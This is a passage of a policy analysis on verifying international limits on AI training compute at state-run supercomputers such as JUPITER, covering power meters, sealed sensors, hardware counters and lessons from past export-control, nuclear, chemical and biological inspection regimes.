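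There is less published evidence on network traffic. Rahman and Tajdari's counters include the data moving in and out of each processor. On machines with up to eight processors, their classifier detected at least 99.6% of the disguised training that ran on several processors at once. There seems to be no comparable test of a sealed network recorder against an operator who is hiding training. That would require a way to check from the traffic that a cluster ran only its declared work, which Baker and colleagues list as an unsolved research problem.

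### Why laboratory accuracy does not carry over

In a laboratory, researchers choose the jobs, label them and test the classifier on similar ones. A host state with something to hide would have months to study the monitoring method and could try approaches that no researcher had thought of. In experiments, Rahman and Tajdari's classifier recognised every disguise it had learned from, but its detection rate fell as low as 43% on an unfamiliar one designed with knowledge of an earlier version of the classifier.

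The false-positive rate in that study was about 3% over 30-second windows. A machine with 25,000 processors produces 72 million such windows a day, so about 2.2 million would wrongly indicate training. There would be fewer investigations than that, because errors within one job would tend to occur together and a verifier would combine windows before asking any questions. The accuracy for a single window is therefore a poor guide to how many false accusations a year of monitoring would produce.

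Supercomputers also run a wider range of work than the experiments covered. The facility simulation compared training only with inference, not with climate models or fluid dynamics. Kimpson and colleagues acknowledge that other programs with a regular cycle would trigger their detector. Many scientific simulations repeat a cycle of computing a time step and exchanging data between nodes, so a public supercomputer may well run many such programs.

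Kimpson's detector would also be difficult to use on a machine with hundreds of science projects, because somebody would first need to record each kind of permitted work, and record it again when programs changed. The detector only checks whether work matches a declaration, so it was correctly in alarm 99.8% of the time during undeclared non-AI work. Recordings from one day were not enough either, because a detector trained on a few minutes of one day's inference flagged 29% of the same kind of work on other days.

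The recordings are a weak point. If they are incomplete or contain work that they should not, the detector may raise constant alarms or, worse, miss hidden training. Kimpson writes that "a quiet monitor is no evidence of a working one", and therefore wants the verifier to witness the recordings and regularly test the detector with known training. But witnesses would need to know what the operator was running at the time, which is much of what a host hoped to avoid by accepting a sealed sensor instead of inspectors.

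A more basic problem is that a permitted-use facility might be allowed to train models. AI Factories exist largely for that purpose. Under a limit like the one Scher and colleagues propose, other states would need to know both that a training run took place and how large it was. A detector that correctly recognised the Apertus run as training would not show whether the run had used 10²³ or 10²⁵ FLOP.

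### How much computing a power meter can account for

Every operation uses energy, so a meter that records the total gives some limit on how large a run could have been. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, tested this on Nvidia A100 processors and found that the limit was weak.

The energy needed for one operation varies with the number format, the data and the chip's voltage. For declared work in 16-bit arithmetic, they measured between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation. The verifier has to allow for the high figure, although the work may really have cost the low one. The hidden computing that a meter reading cannot exclude is therefore at most

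energy that the declared work may not have needed ÷ lowest energy cost of a hidden operation.

The lowest measured energy for a hidden operation was about 0.51 picojoules. Each declared operation could therefore leave enough energy for about two hidden ones ((2.19 − 1.10) ÷ 0.51). Uncertainty about the chip's idle power leaves room for slightly more, and the processor's spare time separately limits how many can run.

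In the worst case, the undeclared work that the meter could miss is 1.16 times everything the machine could do in the declared format, so the meter can't rule out any amount of undeclared work. This upper limit is deliberately cautious. In an actual test, the total energy still looked consistent with the declared work when the machine also did undeclared work equal to 41% of capacity.

More information tightens the limit. The last column below applies their fractions to JUPITER, which could perform about 6.3 × 10²⁶ operations a year at its 16-bit peak of 20 exaFLOP per second.

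| What the verifier has | Hidden computing it cannot exclude | On JUPITER, per year |
|---|---|---|
| Total power, and confirmation of the declared work and its number format | 116% of capacity | 7 × 10²⁶ |
| The same, plus re-running the declared work on its own hardware | 34% | 2 × 10²⁶ |
| The same, plus every further restriction they consider, including assumptions about the hidden work | 5.9% | 4 × 10²⁵ |

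JUPITER's processors are newer than the A100, so these figures are only a rough guide. They suggest that a power meter could help enforce a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP under the most favourable assumptions. It could not enforce a limit of 10²⁵, since even the last row leaves room for several runs of that size. Measuring how power use varies over time, as well as the total, would help only to show that some training was happening.

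### What the main proposals require on site

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) set out an early and influential design for checking how AI models are trained. Software built into the chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model held in the chips' memory. The developer would keep enough information about each training run to prove how it had produced the model in the snapshot. Governments would also monitor the chip supply chain so that nobody could assemble a large stock of untracked chips. Inspectors would have to retrieve the snapshots and examine the training records, but they would not need to watch the operators permanently.

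In 2025, Baker and colleagues proposed six layers of verification, each of which should be able to reveal a violation if the others fail. They designed the layers for projects that use thousands of AI chips for months, which would include a long run on JUPITER.

- Security features in the chips need suitable chips and confidence in how the manufacturer made them.
- Network recorders and power sensors (two separate layers) need installation, seals and later checks. Both also need a secure set of computers, on site or elsewhere, to analyse the data and re-run declared work.
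- Whistleblower programmes and staff interviews need regular contact with the people who run the machine.
- National intelligence needs no permission.

According to Baker and colleagues, states would need relatively little preparation to use the layers that depend on people, but the technical layers can probably be circumvented until research makes substantial progress. A host that accepts sensors but refuses interviews is therefore offering only the less mature layers. If it refuses both, other states have to rely on intelligence gathering.

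Harack and colleagues make deliberately pessimistic assumptions, including that states will use AI for secret military and intelligence work and will still need to prove compliance. One of their schemes involves installing special-purpose verification hardware in data centres and building a "mutually verified data center" that both sides trust. This centre could check confidential information and release only the result. A German ministry could then let the centre examine a JUPITER job without showing American officials the code. Somebody would still have to install the devices at Jülich and confirm that they covered the whole machine.

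Scher and Thiergart rely more on physical access at first. Inspectors would count the chips and set up cameras, and the operator would keep a record of what the chips did. A trusted data centre would re-run part of the declared work. If no more than a few chip-hours remained unexplained, a large training run could not have taken place.

One method they find especially promising does not suit supercomputers. It gives the chips in each group (128 in their example) fast connections to one another but only a slow connection to everything else. The chips can still process text queries, but they cannot be used efficiently in a much larger training run. Inspectors could check the wiring without seeing any code. However, a climate model spread over thousands of nodes needs fast connections between all of them, just as training does, and those connections are a large part of what makes the machine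 a supercomputer.

### Disagreement over how ready the hardware is

A secure add-on device could sit beside an AI chip, monitor it and carry out checks. In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart expected that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. They also wrote that most of the mechanisms they reviewed would need years of research, and that inspections could often substitute for missing technology.

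Baker and colleagues are more cautious about add-on devices. They agree that engineers could fit some versions to existing machines, but the strongest network recorders would have to intercept all the traffic between chips, which would require changes to proprietary equipment that manufacturers sometimes package together with the chip. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (April 2026) still described the broader framework for such devices as being at an early design stage. This is compatible with the two-year estimate, which presumably assumed a serious effort, whereas Baker and colleagues found only $4.1 million in grants for this work in 2024.

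Harack and colleagues classify rules on data-centre computing as unverifiable today but verifiable after five years of serious effort. They think this will not require speculative advances in technology. They treat investment as the main condition, whereas Baker and colleagues put more weight on technical problems that may prove hard.

Researchers also disagree about whether power readings and counters can expose a state that is hiding training. Scher and Thiergart considered this "likely difficult" against a well-resourced government, though more feasible with temporary access to the code. Rahman and Tajdari conclude that the party trying to detect the training has the advantage, at least on multi-processor machines with secure counters. Much of the difference comes from the assumption that the counters are secure. Gargiulo and Kulp do not think counters alone can be trusted when the operator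 controls both hardware and software, so they would add an external probe. They expect the probe to require physical access and probably continuous on-site monitoring.

The distinction between training and inference may become less useful. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that developers now gain capability by spending more computing on inference and by adapting existing models. As training and inference become more alike, a sensor designed to tell them apart could become less accurate, and a limit that counts only training would cover less of the computing that produces capability.

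External power sensors currently look like the most practical technical option for a machine that already exists. They do not depend on the host's chips being secure, and researchers have tested them against disguised work. But the probe experiments used one processor each, the facility test used simulated data, and neither provides a reliable total for training compute. Other states could therefore use sealed sensors to decide when to question the host, but the host would have to let someone in to answer those questions.

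### What remains with no site access

If a host allows no visits and its chips cannot sign trustworthy reports, other states can still confirm that the machine exists and estimate its size and power use. For Frontier, another government could identify the building and its cooling equipment in satellite images, and compare the count of 37,632 processors with anything AMD disclosed. It could also follow published awards and re-run some of the science on its own computers. For everything else, including what ran during the 22 million node-hours left over in the earlier example, it would depend on what the Department of Energy chose to report.

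## What inspecting a state-run facility has involved in earlier agreements

Governments have let foreigners inspect their laboratories, reactors and computing centres, usually in return for something such as a computer they could not build, nuclear fuel, or similar access to a rival's sites. The terms ranged from American security around a foreign computer to no inspection.

| Case | Who ran it | What use it allowed | What outsiders could check | What the state could keep from them |
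|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather Cray in New Delhi, until 1994 | An Indian government forecasting centre | Weather forecasting | Use of the machine, under American security | Its work on other computers |
| CIRUS reactor in India, from 1960 | India's Department of Atomic Energy | "Peaceful purposes" | Nothing by right | Everything |
| Comprehensive nuclear safeguards | The state or companies in it | Anything except nuclear explosives | Accounts and material at declared plants | Areas outside the agreed inspection points, and some military material such as submarine fuel |
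| US voluntary offer, from 1980 | The US government and American companies | Civilian work, with no limit on the separate weapons programme | Plants chosen from a list that the US draws up | Anything of "direct national security significance" |
| Small-scale chemical facility | A body the state approves, often a defence laboratory | Research, medicine, pharmaceuticals and protection | Production, equipment and stocks | Unrelated secrets |
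| Biodefence laboratories | Mostly governments | Protective and other peaceful work | Nothing by right | Everything |

The Cray is the closest case to Frontier or JUPITER, because India accepted outside limits on how its own government used a computer.

### The weather Cray in New Delhi

In the mid-1980s India wanted an American supercomputer to forecast the monsoon. The machine could also help design nuclear weapons, and some Americans feared the technology would reach the Soviet Union. The Christian Science Monitor's *Planned sale of US computer to India points up snags in relations* reported a tentative agreement on safeguards in December 1986, after a year of deadlock.

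India and the United States signed the final agreements in October 1987. India had asked for a two-processor Cray X-MP/24 but accepted a less powerful computer, according to the Los Angeles Times' *India Gets OK to Buy Advanced U.S. Computer*. The United States thus limited the machine's power as well as who could use it.

The Cray went to the National Centre for Medium Range Weather Forecasting, a government body. According to *Fray over Cray* (Martin and Raghuram, 1996), the United States kept the machine under direct American security until 1994 and blocked its use in space and nuclear research.

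These limits applied to the Indian state's own projects. In May 1992 the Times of India reported that aeronautical engineers had tried to use the Cray for "urgent calculations" on a combat aircraft and surface-to-surface missiles but could not get access. Auerbach (1993) retold the story in the Washington Post article *Cray Deal a Casualty of Atomic Weapon Fears*. This episode may be the clearest public example of an outside government keeping a state's defence work off the state's own computer. If India alone had vetted users, it would probably have let the engineers in, since they were working on government programmes.

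The incident is only modest evidence that the safeguards worked. Cray officials cited it in 1993 to defend the safeguards planned for a second sale to India that had already fallen through. The engineers had also asked openly. A forecaster who ran missile calculations labeled as weather work would have been harder to stop, and no public record shows whether anyone tried.

Cray had built the second machine, a $10 million supercomputer, for the Indian Institute of Science in Bangalore, but American officials argued for two years about how to make sure nobody would use it for weapons. India withdrew from the purchase in December 1992. By then it had spent a similar sum developing its own supercomputer, the Param, which it could use in its nuclear programme without anyone's permission. Auerbach reported that the Param was 28 times as powerful as the Cray.

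Cray representatives blamed the US government for creating a competitor. Gary Milhollin, whose Wisconsin Project on Nuclear Arms Control campaigned against such exports, replied that India's need to build its own machine vindicated the policy. He had a point about delay, since the best Crays were still far more powerful than the Param. But the United States could influence India's computing only while India needed American machines.

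Inconsistent American policy also weakened that influence. The Wisconsin Project's *Made in America* describes how IBM installed a supercomputer at the Bangalore institute in 1994. By June 1997 IBM had upgraded it from 1.4 billion to 5.8 billion operations per second, even though published reports had linked the institute to missile work.

### Thirty-six conditions for exported computers

The American export rules of the 1990s describe safeguards in much more detail than the public accounts of the New Delhi Cray do. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations* (1996) lists 36 possible conditions, and officials chose which ones to attach to each licence. The buyer had to sign a safeguard plan, and the buyer's government had to certify the plan and promise to report any evidence of trouble to Washington.

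Among other things, the officials could require that:

- The exporter keep representatives at the computing centre, and have them present when staff created accounts, assigned passwords or generated daily logs.
- Security staff read the usage logs every day, keep them for at least a year, and suspend a running job if they needed to examine its output.
- Nationals of seven countries, including Iran and North Korea, stay off the machine unless the Bureau gave written permission. Nobody else could do work on it for them either.
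- Security staff and the exporter certify each program before it used the machine's full resources. Users could not then modify the program.
- Users stay within a monthly limit on processor time unless the Bureau authorised more.
- An independent consultant audit the machine's use every quarter, at the buyer's expense.
- The buyer admit American officials or the exporter's staff at short notice, at least once a year, and let them examine source code and data.

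The rule provided for resident staff, log reviews and bans on certain users. It also set an early limit on processor time, similar to a limit on training compute. If the full list applied, the buyer could keep almost nothing on the machine secret from the United States.

But the security staff worked for the buyer, so a government that wanted to misuse its computer could have chosen people who would help. The rule partly dealt with this by denying the operator the most powerful administrative tools. Only the exporter's representatives could read the operating system's source code or change the password system. The exporter also did all the maintenance and controlled the spare parts, which the United States could cut off after a violation. On Frontier, by contrast, the operator's own administrators can create accounts and alter the logs.

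An arrangement this strict would be hard to repeat on a large research machine. Frontier and JUPITER have many users at distant institutions, and some bring confidential data. The 1996 conditions generally banned remote terminals and forbade connections to outside computers without permission, so Germany could hardly run JUPITER for European researchers under them.

American officials disagreed about whether Cray should be allowed to sell a supercomputer to an Israeli university network. Cray argued that a bomb designer would not want to reveal secret data and software over an open network. An official who opposed the sale said that "safeguards are impossible with such wide access", according to Wisconsin Project's *Israel Gets High-Speed Computers*. The Energy Department first voted against the sale, then changed its mind because it reasoned that scientists who wanted to work on bombs would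 run less risk of detection on smaller in-house machines. An open machine probably discourages secret work by its ordinary users, but it does less to discourage a host state that can reserve the whole machine and disconnect it from the network.

### How well the export safeguards worked

There appears to be no public count of the violations that American inspectors found or missed. In 1998 the GAO, Congress's auditor, reported that the US government did little to monitor compliance with safeguard plans and relied largely on exporters. Visits after delivery could confirm where a computer was but not how its owner used it, and some governments, including China's, had not always allowed these visits. This suggests that the conditions were weaker in practice than their written terms implied.

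Several buyers avoided safeguards altogether. Wisconsin Project's *Israel Gets U.S. Supercomputer for Secret Military Site* describes one case. American officials had voted against sending a supercomputer to Israel because the site was secret and US personnel could not enter. The US government then raised the performance threshold for requiring a security plan to 7,000 million theoretical operations per second, which exempted the machine, and the sale went ahead. A mobile phone now easily exceeds that threshold.

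Russia's atomic energy ministry told American officials that it wanted supercomputers for environmental modelling, but its minister later admitted in a letter that one of them would help to "confirm the reliability" of Russia's nuclear weapons. The United States refused that sale, according to Wisconsin Project's *U.S. Says "No" to Supercomputers for Russia's Nuclear Weapon Labs*. Silicon Graphics computers still reached the Russian weapons laboratory at Chelyabinsk. Wisconsin Project's *Rein In Technology Exports* reports that Silicon Graphics' chief executive said the company had not known what the laboratory did, although Chelyabinsk had designed warheads since 1955.

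The accounts of the Russian and Israeli cases come from an organisation that opposed the exports. They show that a government will sometimes describe weapons work as science, and that an exporter's commercial interest can weaken the safeguards over time. Because both cases concern sales without effective safeguards, they are not evidence that resident staff and daily log checks fail.

The standard plan became lighter as well. Under *Security Safeguard Plans (SSPs)*, the successor agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security, asked for two years of logs and kept the right to inspect at short notice and examine programs. The standard version dropped the exporter's resident staff and the quarterly outside audit, leaving daily control to the buyer's own security personnel. Most commercial buyers only had to certify their use. In return, the plan forbade upgrades that raised the computer's performance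 without permission, a restriction missing from EuroHPC's upgrade rules.

As of August 2026, the Export Administration Regulations' *Unique Application and Submission Requirements* still require a signed safeguard plan when an exporter applies to send a high performance computer to certain countries. For large data centres abroad, the regulations' *Data Center VEU Authorization Guidelines* let the US government approve an operator in advance, based partly on its plans or record in physical, cyber and personnel security.

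### CIRUS and the promise of peaceful use

American caution about India's computers began with a research reactor later called CIRUS. Canada agreed to supply the 40-megawatt reactor in 1956, and the United States sold India heavy water for it. India's Department of Atomic Energy began running it at Trombay, near Mumbai, in 1960. The reactor could produce up to about 10 kilograms of plutonium a year, enough for at least one bomb.

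India promised to use the CIRUS reactor and its products only for peaceful purposes, but Canada obtained no right to inspect it. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which now inspects nuclear sites around the world, did not exist until 1957. India also learned to make the reactor's fuel, which further reduced Canada's influence.

On 18 May 1974 India tested a nuclear device made with plutonium from the CIRUS reactor and called it a "peaceful nuclear explosion". Canada's prime minister had written to India's in 1971 that Canada would not accept any nuclear explosion as peaceful. India had not agreed to that interpretation, and the 1956 agreement did not define "peaceful". Canada suspended nuclear cooperation within days, but India kept the reactor and ran it until 2010.

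Inspectors might not have prevented the test, since India could have expelled them. But they would probably have seen spent fuel go to the nearby plant where India separated plutonium, and could have reported this years before the test. A clearer definition of what India had promised would also have helped, because India could hardly have claimed to be keeping its promise. A promise to use a supercomputer only for "scientific research" would have the same weakness, since a host state could call almost any large language model scientific.

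Canada obtained better terms for a power reactor it supplied in Rajasthan, and IAEA inspectors began checking it in the early 1970s. There is no public evidence that India took plutonium from that reactor for weapons. This is only weak evidence that the inspections worked, because India already had plutonium from CIRUS and did not need Rajasthan's.

### Safeguards on one facility or on the whole state

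The inspections in Rajasthan covered a particular facility and its nuclear material, an arrangement known as item-specific safeguards. A state under these safeguards can run an uninspected reactor next to an inspected one. The IAEA approved its first rules for them in 1961 and limited them to small reactors. According to NTI (the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit organisation), it added large reactors in 1964 and in 1968 completed a new set of rules, INFCIRC/66, that also covered fuel plants. The IAEA still applies item-specific safeguards in India, Israel and Pakistan, which are outside the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT).

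Most other states have a comprehensive agreement. The model text, the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (INFCIRC/153, 1972), requires a state without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards on all nuclear material "in all peaceful nuclear activities within its territory", or anywhere else under its control. A deal that covers JUPITER alone would resemble an item-specific agreement, while the draft by Scher and colleagues, which would cover every cluster above a certain size, is closer to a comprehensive one.

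Both kinds of agreement treat the government as the party that might cheat. The IAEA verifies that a state complies with its own undertakings (Bytchkov and Carlson, 2024). Theft of uranium is mainly a matter for the state's police. User vetting on a supercomputer resembles that police work, since it looks for users who deceive the operator, not for a state that directs the operator.

A comprehensive agreement requires the state to keep accounts of its nuclear material and report them. Inspectors then measure a sample themselves. For each part of a plant they calculate the "material unaccounted for":

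starting stock + receipts and production − shipments and losses − stock actually found.

If a plant starts with 100 kilograms of plutonium, receives 50 and ships 60, it should have 90. If inspectors find 89, one kilogram is unaccounted for, perhaps because of measurement error. The IAEA counts 8 kilograms of plutonium as a "significant quantity", roughly what a state might need for a first bomb.

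The state still keeps some things private. On routine visits, inspectors may enter only the "strategic points" agreed for each plant, according to *International Safeguards*, a set of lecture notes. The state can reject individual inspectors and have its own officials accompany the others. After making arrangements with the agency, it may also take material out of safeguards for some non-explosive military uses, such as submarine fuel. Under the rules in a briefing book from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026), only the agency's governing board and staff who need the information may receive details of what inspectors learn. The board may publish summary lists of safeguarded items, but publishing anything more requires the consent of the states concerned.

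Because of these limits, inspectors missed secret weapons work in Iraq, which had a comprehensive agreement. They regularly visited its declared reactors at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, but learned only after the 1991 Gulf War that Iraq had been doing weapons work in other buildings on the same site. The IAEA acknowledges that its system had focused mainly on what states declared. In 1997 the agency approved the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and access to more places.

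An inspector at a supercomputing centre could make the same mistake. Jülich has other computers besides JUPITER, and a complete account of one machine would not cover a training run on another. Even on one machine, an operator could show an inspector only the nodes reserved for science.

### The US voluntary offer and its security exclusion

The NPT does not require the five nuclear-weapon states it recognises to accept safeguards. In the 1960s this worried West Germany and Japan, whose nuclear companies would face inspections that their American competitors would not. President Johnson offered in 1967 to open American facilities to the IAEA as well, and the resulting agreement took effect in 1980.

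The US offer excludes activities with "direct national security significance". The US government decides which activities those are, draws up the list of eligible facilities and can remove a facility later. The IAEA may then choose which listed facilities to inspect. It has chosen only a few of the more than 200 on the list, partly because it prefers to spend its limited budget on states that have promised not to build weapons. When the agency introduced the Additional Protocol, states with comprehensive agreements that wanted to adopt it had to accept the whole text, but the nuclear-weapon states could choose which parts to accept.

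This arrangement was reasonable for its original purpose. The United States already had nuclear weapons, so inspectors did not need to prove that it was not making any. The offer mainly showed allies that American companies would share the burden, and it gave inspectors some experience with advanced plants.

An agreement on AI training would need to do more than that, because the United States would itself be promising not to exceed a limit. If the agreement copied the exclusion, the Department of Energy could remove a machine from inspection by declaring its work important to national security. Venado, for example, would have left the list of machines open to inspection when Los Alamos moved it to a classified network.

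### The single small-scale facility in the Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 bans chemical weapons for all its members, including those with nuclear weapons. But it lets each member make small amounts of the most dangerous agents, such as sarin and mustard gas, because doctors and soldiers need them to test antidotes, detectors and protective clothing. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out inspections under the convention, calls these agents Schedule 1 chemicals.

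The Chemical Weapons Convention's rules on Schedule 1 chemicals are the closest existing model for a permitted-use tier, because they allow a state-run facility to do dangerous work within limits. Part VI of the Verification Annex, reproduced in the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, allows a state to hold no more than 1 tonne of these chemicals for permitted purposes at any time, and to acquire no more than 1 tonne in a year. The permitted purposes are research, medicine, pharmaceuticals and protection, and the amounts must be no larger than those purposes justify.

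| Place of production | Limit | Declaration and inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Single small-scale facility | The state's overall limit of 1 tonne; no reaction vessel above 100 litres, and no more than 500 litres in total for vessels above 5 litres | Yes |
| One other facility for protective work | 10 kg a year | Yes |
| Other facilities for research, medical or pharmaceutical work | 10 kg a year each | Yes, above 100 g a year |
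| Laboratories for research, medical or pharmaceutical work | Less than 100 g a year each | No |

The state must describe a new small-scale facility to the OPCW, with diagrams and an equipment list, at least 180 days before work begins. It must give the same notice of planned changes. Each year it reports what the facility made, used and stored, and declares what it expects the facility to make in the coming year. Because the state declares its plans in advance, it can't wait for an inspector's questions and then invent a purpose to fit what happened.

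OPCW inspectors first check the size of the vessels and later the quantities, and they can install monitoring instruments. Before a new facility starts work, the state and the OPCW sign an agreement on the details of inspection. The state can send escorts. According to India's National Authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention, a national officer there has to accompany the inspectors, observe everything they do and clear up ambiguities.

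Defence ministries or their agencies run several of these facilities, including Britain's at Porton Down. These military-run facilities have accepted inspections for more than two decades without any public finding that one exceeded its 1-tonne limit. This record is fairly good evidence that a military laboratory can work under international inspection.

A member can also request a "challenge inspection" anywhere in another member's territory if it suspects a violation. The inspected state may use managed access, arranging the visit so that inspectors can answer the agreed question without seeing unrelated secrets. It may cover equipment, remove papers and log off computers. These are sensible precautions in a chemical plant, but logging off a supercomputer could hide what inspectors came to see. No member is publicly known to have requested a challenge inspection.

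The convention's worst failures happened outside the declared laboratories. In March 2018 somebody attacked a former Russian spy in Salisbury, England, with a Novichok nerve agent. The OPCW confirmed Britain's identification of the chemical. Britain blamed the Russian state, which denied responsibility. Months earlier, the OPCW had confirmed that Russia had destroyed its entire declared stockpile. Even a thorough inspection of the declared facility could not have revealed agents made or kept elsewhere.

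The quantity limit is also much easier to set for chemicals than for computing. Members have declared about 72,000 tonnes of chemical weapons since the convention began, so 1 tonne is enough for research but very little for a war. A useful research supercomputer can't stay so far below a militarily or economically important level. To be unable to reach 10²⁴ FLOP in a year, at the speed and utilisation assumed earlier, a machine could have only about 80 processors:

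80 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × (3.15 × 10⁷ seconds) ≈ 10²⁴ FLOP.

The largest AI Factories will have 25,000 AI chips. A physical limit like the Chemical Weapons Convention's 100-litre cap on reaction vessels at a small-scale facility would therefore make a public supercomputer useless for most of its present work, unless the limit were set much higher. Without a physical limit, inspectors would have to check how the operator used the machine.

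### Protective work under the Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention took effect in 1975, 22 years before the chemical treaty, and has no inspectors. Article I bans biological agents in types and quantities that have no justification for "prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". It sets no numerical limit like the chemical treaty's 1 tonne. A government can keep anthrax to test a vaccine and decides for itself how much it needs.

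The Biological Weapons Convention had no provision for routine inspections, and the Soviet Union exploited this almost immediately. Although it was one of the treaty's three founding sponsors, it ran a very large secret weapons programme, partly inside civilian-looking pharmaceutical institutes. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 60 people, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. President Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had continued. Russia, Britain and the United States then agreed to visit one another's sites, but the visits stopped after a few years and never included Russia's military laboratories.

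American biodefence work has also caused disputes. In 2001 journalists revealed that US agencies had built a small production plant from commercial equipment and a model of a Soviet germ bomb. Officials said both projects were defensive and therefore legal, which may well be right. But the United States had not told other members of the Biological Weapons Convention about the projects, and those members had no way to check the officials' claim.

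In 2022 Russia accused the United States and Ukraine of running a weapons programme in Ukrainian laboratories. It presented no convincing evidence, and the UN Security Council rejected its request for an investigation. An inspection system would probably have helped both accused countries, because Ukraine could have invited inspectors to refute the charge. Without such a system, a host state falsely accused of secret training on its supercomputer would have the same problem.

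Members of the Biological Weapons Convention exchange yearly reports to build confidence, but the public can't read most of them. In 2025, 74 of the 113 members that submitted a report restricted access to it, according to Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* The article also gives the main reasons governments resist visits to biodefence laboratories. Weapons work can look just like legitimate research, visitors might learn commercial secrets, and staff can clean up a laboratory quickly. All three reasons also apply to supercomputers.

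Negotiators worked through the 1990s on a legally binding inspection protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention, until the United States rejected it in 2001. In September 2025, President Trump surprised other members by proposing an AI system to verify the convention. The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* noted that this seemed to reverse more than two decades of American opposition. Software could compare published reports and spot unusual purchases, but inspectors would still need the legal right to enter a laboratory.

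Russia's position is also ambiguous. The Russian Foreign Ministry (2024) said it had proposed a verification method and a way to investigate alleged violations. But CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) reported in August that Russia and Iran have been the two delegations raising objections in the present talks. At the ninth session, the United States questioned the phrase "legally-binding" in the text on verification.

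By the end of that session, the delegates had agreed, at least informally, on 93.5% of their draft report and almost all of its verification text, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). But the verification text only describes what a future working group would discuss, including prohibited activities, quantities of agents, and equipment, according to a United Nations transcript. It does not create inspectors. Because the talks work by consensus, any member can still block the report.

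The last scheduled session on the Biological Weapons Convention opened in Geneva on 7 December 2026. The UN Secretary-General told delegates that the convention still has no way to verify compliance (The Brussels Times, *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons*, 2026). Even if the delegates agree on everything that week, members would have to adopt the result at a review conference in 2027 and then negotiate the verification system itself. Adding inspections to an agreement on AI training after it is signed would likely take a long time.

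### Where the comparison with computing breaks down

Nuclear inspectors can often reconstruct what a state did years earlier. In 1992 North Korea told the IAEA that it had separated a small amount of plutonium once, in 1990. Inspectors took samples, and the mix of isotopes, which officials could not alter, showed that North Korea had separated plutonium on several occasions.

A finished computation leaves much less behind. JUPITER's processors would look the same after a month of language-model training as after a month of climate modelling. The trained model is a file. At 16-bit precision, a model the size of the larger Apertus takes up

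70 × 10⁹ parameters × 2 bytes = 140 gigabytes,

which fits on a memory stick. The operator can copy it elsewhere and delete the original. An inspector who arrived afterwards might have little to examine except the operator's own usage logs.

Some evidence of a run is independent, such as the electricity supplier's meter readings, interviews with engineers, and the recollections of other researchers, who may remember that the machine was closed. Old records can also help if there are enough of them. When South Africa gave up its nuclear weapons, IAEA inspectors used years of operating records, along with measurements and interviews, to check how much enriched uranium it had made. But South Africa wanted to be believed, and the uranium was still there to measure. A computing run would leave an equivalent physical trace only if other states had installed devices, such as sealed power sensors,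 before it began.

Computing is easier to measure than plutonium. A large plant that separates 8 tonnes of plutonium a year, with a measurement error of 1%, could lose track of 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities, through that error alone. Software can count node-hours exactly, so a supercomputer log that is complete and has not been falsified contains almost no such error. Inspectors would still have to check that nobody had falsified the log or left anything out, but they would spend less time than nuclear inspectors on statistical arguments.

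Inspectors of an AI supercomputer would have less time than some nuclear inspectors do. The IAEA aims to detect a diversion of plutonium that a state could quickly turn into a bomb within about a month, and allows a year for less dangerous material such as natural uranium. JUPITER at 40% utilisation could perform 10²⁵ FLOP in about two weeks. A yearly visit like the one in the American export rules could therefore come months after a run of that size had ended and the operator had deleted the files.

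## Setting terms for a state-run machine in a permitted-use tier

A negotiator who has to set terms for a machine like JUPITER has roughly four options:

- accept the machine on the host's word and its published awards
- accept it with sealed devices and periodic visits
- accept it with continuing operator inspection, meaning checks by another state or an international body on the operator's site, staff, systems and records
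- exclude state-run machines above a set size.

No published proposal appears to compare these options for a public supercomputer, so the comparison below is a synthesis. Its detection times are rough estimates that assume a limit of 10²⁵ FLOP and a machine of JUPITER's class, which could reach that limit in about two weeks.

### Four options for a negotiator

| Option | What a violation would look like | Who would notice, and how soon | Cost to the host | If the host withdraws consent |
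|---|---|---|---|---|
| Host's word and published awards | A run on the host's own time, labelled as other work or left out of the declaration | Researchers shut out of the machine, an engineer or an intelligence agency, after months or never | Some paperwork | Reports stop, and other states lose the little they had |
| Sealed devices and periodic visits | Power use that resembles training when the host has declared none, or a broken seal | The monitoring body, within about a day if alarms leave the site, otherwise at the next visit | Installation, interruptions and repeated visits by technicians | The devices go silent at once, but nobody sees what the machine does next |
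| Continuing operator inspection | Hours, accounts or jobs that the operator cannot explain | Inspectors, probably within days | Resident foreigners, slower maintenance and some risk to secrets | Inspectors leave, and the host could finish a run two weeks later |
| Exclusion above a set size | A machine over the limit, or several small ones working together | Intelligence agencies or suppliers, after weeks or months | Most of the machine's scientific value | The host switches the machine back on, and satellites may detect the heat |

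Other states can reasonably accept a small machine on the host's word. Scher and Thiergart, in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, would first exempt chips that could not support a large training run, to spare their owners the burden of checks. At the speed and utilisation assumed earlier, about 800 processors would need a year to reach 10²⁵ FLOP. For a machine below that size, other states would mainly have to confirm that it had not grown.

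Sealed devices still require site visits. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a system that could be fitted to existing chips and keeps all confidential data on site, but the system depends on guards and inspections to confirm that the devices are wired correctly. The terms should also require the devices to send any alarms off site daily. With quarterly visits alone, a two-week run could end eleven weeks before anyone read the meter.

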